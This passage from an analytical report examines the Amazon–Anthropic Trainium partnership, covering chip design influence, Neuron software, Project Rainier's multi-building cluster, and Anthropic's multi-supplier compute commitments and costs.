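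The figures don't show that Amazon has shifted the Trainium family towards Anthropic's need for memory bandwidth. Trainium3 has about 70% more bandwidth than Trainium2 and the same computing speed at 16 bits, so the balance moved sharply towards memory in that format. At 8 bits, which Anthropic's engineers prefer where they can use it, the balance moved slightly towards computing speed. Trainium4's target keeps the balance about the same, when each chip is measured in the smallest format that speeds up its arithmetic. Anthropic also trains models and reads long prompts, so it may want more computing speed as well as more bandwidth.

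SemiAnalysis's own later reporting also fits poorly with the idea of Anthropic as a custom silicon partner. For Trainium3, Patel and colleagues write that Annapurna designed the logic, the Taiwanese firm Alchip did the physical layout and packaging, and Synopsys licensed some of the connection circuits. Marvell had offered a competing design and lost, largely because of its poor work on Trainium2. In this account, Annapurna is the client that decides what to build, and Anthropic has no stated role. Anthropic could still have strongly influenced what Annapurna asked for.

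Amazon's clearest move towards faster decoding came in December 2026 with Trainium3SR, which uses Trainium3 for prefill and a new chip, with its memory in fast SRAM, for decode. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that the model Ergo produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. 智东西 describes Ergo and Trainium3SR as designed together. Ergo, which is Amazon's own model, is the only specific model that a report links to the design of Trainium hardware.

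### Who the software is for

Anthropic's known contributions to the software are mostly bug reports and feedback. Diamant said he had shown Anthropic a new profiler feature that points out likely bottlenecks and suggests fixes. An engineer named Tristan, almost certainly Tristan Hume, called it "the dream of every performance engineer."

Anthropic has also written a lot of code for its own use. According to Patel and colleagues, it runs Claude on Trainium with its own inference engine and only its own NKI kernels. Amazon's model-rental service, Bedrock, uses a private version of vLLM for open models. Amazon plans to publish a library of ready-made kernels, but Diamant said Amazon had built these for its own purposes.

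Anthropic could have asked for some of Amazon's additions, such as NKI's controls over instruction order and data placement, which date only from 2025. Diamant said that "some customers" had requested these controls, but didn't name them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, but it could also have been Decart, a video company that built its entire model in NKI and reached higher utilisation in three to four months than Diamant had expected.

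The order in which Amazon added features may also reflect Anthropic's influence. Neuron can present a chip's eight cores to the programmer separately, in pairs or as one large device. Patel and colleagues write that expert kernel engineers at Amazon and Anthropic want the small units, while most researchers prefer the single device. Trainium3 launched with only the small units, and Amazon planned to add the single device in mid-2026. Amazon thus supported the experts' preference first, though that option may also have been easier to build.

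Other parts of the software are meant for people unlike Anthropic's engineers. Amazon decided to open the source code of the NKI compiler so that outsiders could see how it translates their programs and contribute improvements. It also rebuilt Trainium's support for PyTorch, the most widely used framework for AI research. Researchers used to have to rewrite their training code around an unfamiliar system, but in principle they can now move much of it from an Nvidia GPU by changing "cuda" to "neuron" in the line that selects the device. Chen and Patel say the new version is aimed at everyone except kernel engineers at leading AI labs.

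After using Trainium3 for training for a few weeks, Chen and Patel liked the experience and thought the profiler was much better than Nvidia's or AMD's. But they also ran into bugs, and judged the software "nowhere close" to the maturity of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Trainium did better at inference. Chen and colleagues measured good performance per dollar in their November tests, and also found that Trainium could reach its full memory bandwidth even with small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs could not. Annapurna helped validate the results, but SemiAnalysis has published the benchmark code, so outsiders can check them.

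This pattern makes sense if Anthropic has been Trainium's most important customer. Inference on a few stable models benefits from hand-written kernels, which Anthropic can write itself. Research training needs software that can run thousands of changing experiments without an expert tuning each one, and one company's kernels do little to provide that.

### A chip with other buyers

AWS lists OpenAI, Databricks and Uber as Trainium customers alongside Anthropic. *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report, says that Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium computing power. It also says that 1.4 million Trainium chips have been deployed and that Claude runs on more than a million of them. Anthropic thus had at least 70% of the total, which would give its requests great weight even without a formal role in the design, though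 that weight should shrink as OpenAI's share grows.

Amazon also plans to sell the chips instead of only renting them out. Xie and colleagues report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside sales of Trainium3 would begin in 2027. In December 2025, Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS and into a separate organisation that is led by DeSantis and reports directly to Jassy. A business that sells chips to many buyers has less reason to devote chip area to features that only Anthropic would use, but more reason to listen when Anthropic finds a weakness that every buyer would notice.

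Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, reported in August that Anthropic was co-designing its own inference accelerator, reportedly to be made by Samsung. This counts somewhat against SemiAnalysis's claim, because Anthropic would have less reason to pay for another chip if it could already steer every Trainium decision. It might still want one to have a second source of supply, to bargain for better prices, or to get a design too specialised for Amazon to sell to others.

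The new chip would compete for work that Trainium does now. Gray said in December 2025 that Trainium2 served most of Claude's traffic. Annapurna would be discussing its future designs with a company designing an alternative, and either side might become more careful about what it shared. Companies in this industry often work with their competitors, though. Amazon competes with Nvidia and still plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years.

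The kernel work will probably continue for as long as Anthropic runs Claude on large numbers of Trainium chips, because faster kernels save it money whatever else it builds. Anthropic's advice on future Trainium designs is less certain to continue. Its chip architects will have their own chip to improve, and Annapurna may prefer guidance from customers who aren't building one.

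## Project Rainier and the capacity that followed

The largest result of the partnership so far is Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon built for Anthropic.

### How the cluster fits together

Amazon joins four 16-chip Trainium2 servers into an UltraServer with NeuronLink, its fast connection between chips, so all 64 chips can work as one machine. Amazon puts an UltraServer's peak speed at 83.2 petaflops, which is 64 times the FP8 figure for one chip. Data travels between UltraServers over Amazon's own network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), both within a building and across data centres.

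Amazon wrote in October 2025 that Rainier connects "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, but 500,000 chips would fill only about 7,800 UltraServers of 64 chips each. Amazon probably meant the 16-chip servers, of which there would be about 31,000.

At 667 teraflops per chip in BF16, 500,000 chips have a combined peak of about 333 exaflops, or 333 million trillion operations per second. Rainier equals roughly 133,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by peak compute and about 181,000 by memory bandwidth. In practice, training on any chip runs well below its peak.

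### One training run in several buildings

To train a model on so many chips, engineers typically give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. After every step, the groups average their calculated changes to the weights, and no group can start the next step until it has the result. For a model with a trillion weights, the changes come to about 2 terabytes per step at two bytes per weight. If a step takes ten seconds, two buildings would have to send each other about 200 gigabytes per second.

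Distance also adds delay. Light takes about 5 microseconds to cross a kilometre of glass fibre, so a building 10 kilometres away adds 50 microseconds to every message. This hardly matters for an exchange that happens once per step, but much more for the partial results that chips exchange within each layer of the model. Engineers therefore try to keep that traffic inside an UltraServer. Amazon's two-level network suits this division of traffic.

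Adding chips also brings diminishing returns. Suppose a training step takes 9 seconds of calculation and 1 second of communication. Doubling the number of chips could cut the calculation to 4.5 seconds, but the communication would still take about a second, so training would run about 1.8 times as fast rather than twice as fast. When Amazon announced Rainier, it wrote that at some point a bigger cluster no longer shortens training.

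Breakdowns also become routine at this size. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 500,000 would lose about 11 every hour, and a single failed or slow chip can delay all the others.

Semafor found it puzzling that Amazon would spread one cluster over several buildings when its engineers were working so hard to reduce delays. Annapurna's Hutt replied that the cluster was too big for one building, but that the buildings would act as one computer and Anthropic could train across all of them without splitting the run. Amazon says this is possible because it designs the chips, servers, network, software and buildings itself, and can therefore fix a problem wherever it arises. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Amazon's network, EFA, was still slower and harder to use than Nvidia's InfiniBand and several other alternatives, though its newest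 version had narrowed the gap.

Amazon has not published the speed of a training run that spans several buildings, and neither company has said whether Anthropic has ever trained a single model on the whole cluster.

### Half a million chips or a million

Amazon announced Rainier in December 2024, promising "hundreds of thousands" of Trainium2 chips and more than five times the exaflops Anthropic had used to train its models of the time. If that comparison holds for Rainier's 333 exaflops, Anthropic had been training on less than 67 exaflops, which is equivalent to about 100,000 Trainium2 chips. Amazon did not say which cluster or number format it was comparing with, so outsiders can't check the claim.

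On 29 October 2025, Amazon announced that Rainier was fully operational with nearly 500,000 chips. It also said it expected Claude to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips for training and inference by the end of the year. That total includes all of Anthropic's Trainium2 use, and Rainier accounts for about half of it.

Others soon merged the two figures. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) reported that Rainier itself would grow to a million chips. Even Diamant mentioned "1 million chips" while talking about Rainier on stage that December. But in April 2026 Amazon still put Rainier at nearly half a million chips, while Anthropic said it was using over a million Trainium2 chips in total. Amazon may have repeated its launch figure, so the cluster could have grown by then.

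### The Indiana campus

The best-known Rainier site is an $11 billion campus near Lake Michigan in Indiana. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025), which draws on a CNBC report, the campus had seven buildings in October 2025. Amazon planned 23 more, which would bring the campus to over 2.2 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce.

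SiliconANGLE places all of the nearly 500,000 chips in those seven buildings. But Amazon, which should know best where its own chips are, describes Rainier as spread across multiple data centres and calls the Indiana campus one of its sites. The power figures don't rule out SiliconANGLE's version. If all 30 buildings are the same size, seven of them can draw about 510 megawatts, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip including cooling and networking, which is plausible for Trainium2.

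Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that the buildings use the same air-cooled design AWS was using five years earlier, although AWS was putting them up faster than ever. Amazon says the Indiana site will use no water for cooling from October to March, and will use it for only a few hours on an average day the rest of the year.

SemiAnalysis also counted three AWS campuses nearing completion, all for training Anthropic's models, with a combined capacity of over 1.3 gigawatts. It expected the largest to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips.

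### What Anthropic does with the chips

Amazon and Anthropic both say that Anthropic uses Trainium to train and run Claude, but their announcements refer only to "Claude" or to future versions and don't name any specific model trained on the chips.

Semafor reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had agreed to train the next version of Claude on Rainier. Anthropic released Claude 4 two months later, five months before Amazon declared the cluster fully operational, so that version could have used at most an early part of it. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, is more likely to have been trained on Rainier, but training a large model can take months, and Anthropic could have done much of it elsewhere.

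"Training" can also include the rollouts in reinforcement learning, which Anthropic runs on Trainium, according to SemiAnalysis. A company could adjust all of a model's weights on Google's TPUs, produce the rollouts on Trainium, and truthfully say that it trained the model on both. There is better evidence for Trainium's use in rollouts than in pre-training, the long first stage of learning to predict text.

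Accounts of where Claude's inference runs seem to conflict. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed that Google's cloud was serving most of Anthropic's customers. Three months later, in the session that Kazuya transcribed, Gray said that Trainium2 served most of Claude's traffic across all its products, including the apps, Claude Code and the API.

Both accounts could have been right when they were given. In September, SemiAnalysis thought the new AWS campuses were not yet earning much, partly because of problems assembling the Trainium2 systems. Hundreds of thousands of chips may have come into use between then and Gray's talk. Gray had direct knowledge, whereas SemiAnalysis was estimating from outside. But Gray did not say whether "traffic" meant requests, tokens or computing power. If it meant requests, short ones to a small model could make up most of the traffic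 and still need only a small part of the computing power.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill across all suppliers in the first half of 2026. A chip that handled most of the customer traffic might therefore still do only a modest share of Anthropic's total computing.

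### The agreement of April 2026

Anthropic's next agreement with Amazon was far larger. Its main terms were:

- Anthropic commits more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS technologies. These include Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, as well as tens of millions of Graviton processor cores.
- Anthropic has the option to buy later generations of Trainium.
- Amazon provides up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, including nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026.
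- Amazon invests $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, tied to commercial milestones.
- Amazon expands the capacity for running Claude in Asia and Europe.

AWS also remained Anthropic's primary training and cloud provider for its most important work. Amazon said in its announcement that the two engineering teams were in contact almost daily, on everything from low-level optimisation to the architecture of future chips. The announcement gave no example of a design decision that Anthropic had changed.

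Anthropic needed the capacity quickly. Its annualised revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion, and the company admitted that the growth had made Claude less reliable at busy times. It expected the agreement to bring meaningful capacity within three months.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports a more precise spending commitment from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, as amended on 2 November. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

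The $110 billion probably won't pay for the full 5 gigawatts. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian report based on The Information's figures, says Anthropic signed deals for 14.8 gigawatts in eleven months, at a total cost of about $517 billion. That averages $35 billion per gigawatt, and at this price $110 billion would buy about 3 gigawatts. The deals differ in length and hardware, and Trainium may be cheaper than the average. Still, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion and Amazon has promised to supply up to 5 gigawatts, so there is no reason to expect the two figures to match.

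These figures don't show how much of the gigawatt promised for 2026 is already running. Amazon's overall pace makes the target look achievable. Jassy said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, it would install half a million chips in about 81 days. But Jassy was counting chips for all customers, and he did not say how many were Trainium.

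### Other suppliers, and what they cost

Amazon is only one of Anthropic's large suppliers, as the main commitments reported by Sean and by Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, show:

| Supplier | Main AI chips | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 |
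| Amazon | Trainium | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

Anthropic also agreed in July to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments now total $895.4 billion. The minimum it owes Amazon, $110 billion, is about 12% of that total and about 19% of the order backlog that AWS reported at the end of September. By this rough measure, Amazon's cloud business depends more on Anthropic than Anthropic does on Amazon.

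Anthropic spreads its work over these chips with software it calls its orchestration layer. Forlini reports that the software assigns work to chips, and that the prospectus describes it as the product of years of significant investment. The software lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. Without it, Anthropic could have kernels for every chip family but no efficient way to move work between them.

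In the short term, Anthropic probably depends on Amazon more than the 12% suggests, because many of its other deals are for capacity that suppliers have not yet delivered. If Trainium serves 60% of Claude's traffic, suddenly losing it would leave the other chips with two and a half times their usual load. Orchestration software can redirect the requests, but only to chips with spare capacity.

To keep this flexibility, Anthropic has to write kernels for each chip family and pay its minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If TPUs became the better choice for most of its work in 2028, it could move that work to Google, but it would still owe Amazon an average of $11 billion a year. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said whether Anthropic could meet its minimum by renting Amazon's Nvidia GPUs instead of Trainium.

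Anthropic's suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with it in AI and need chips for their own products. The prospectus warns that they could put their own needs first, and that they might learn about Anthropic's business from its computing requirements. Anthropic has therefore begun leasing data centres that partners will build and run for it, in a programme called Anthropic Direct. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, which is more than the minimum Anthropic owes Amazon over ten years.
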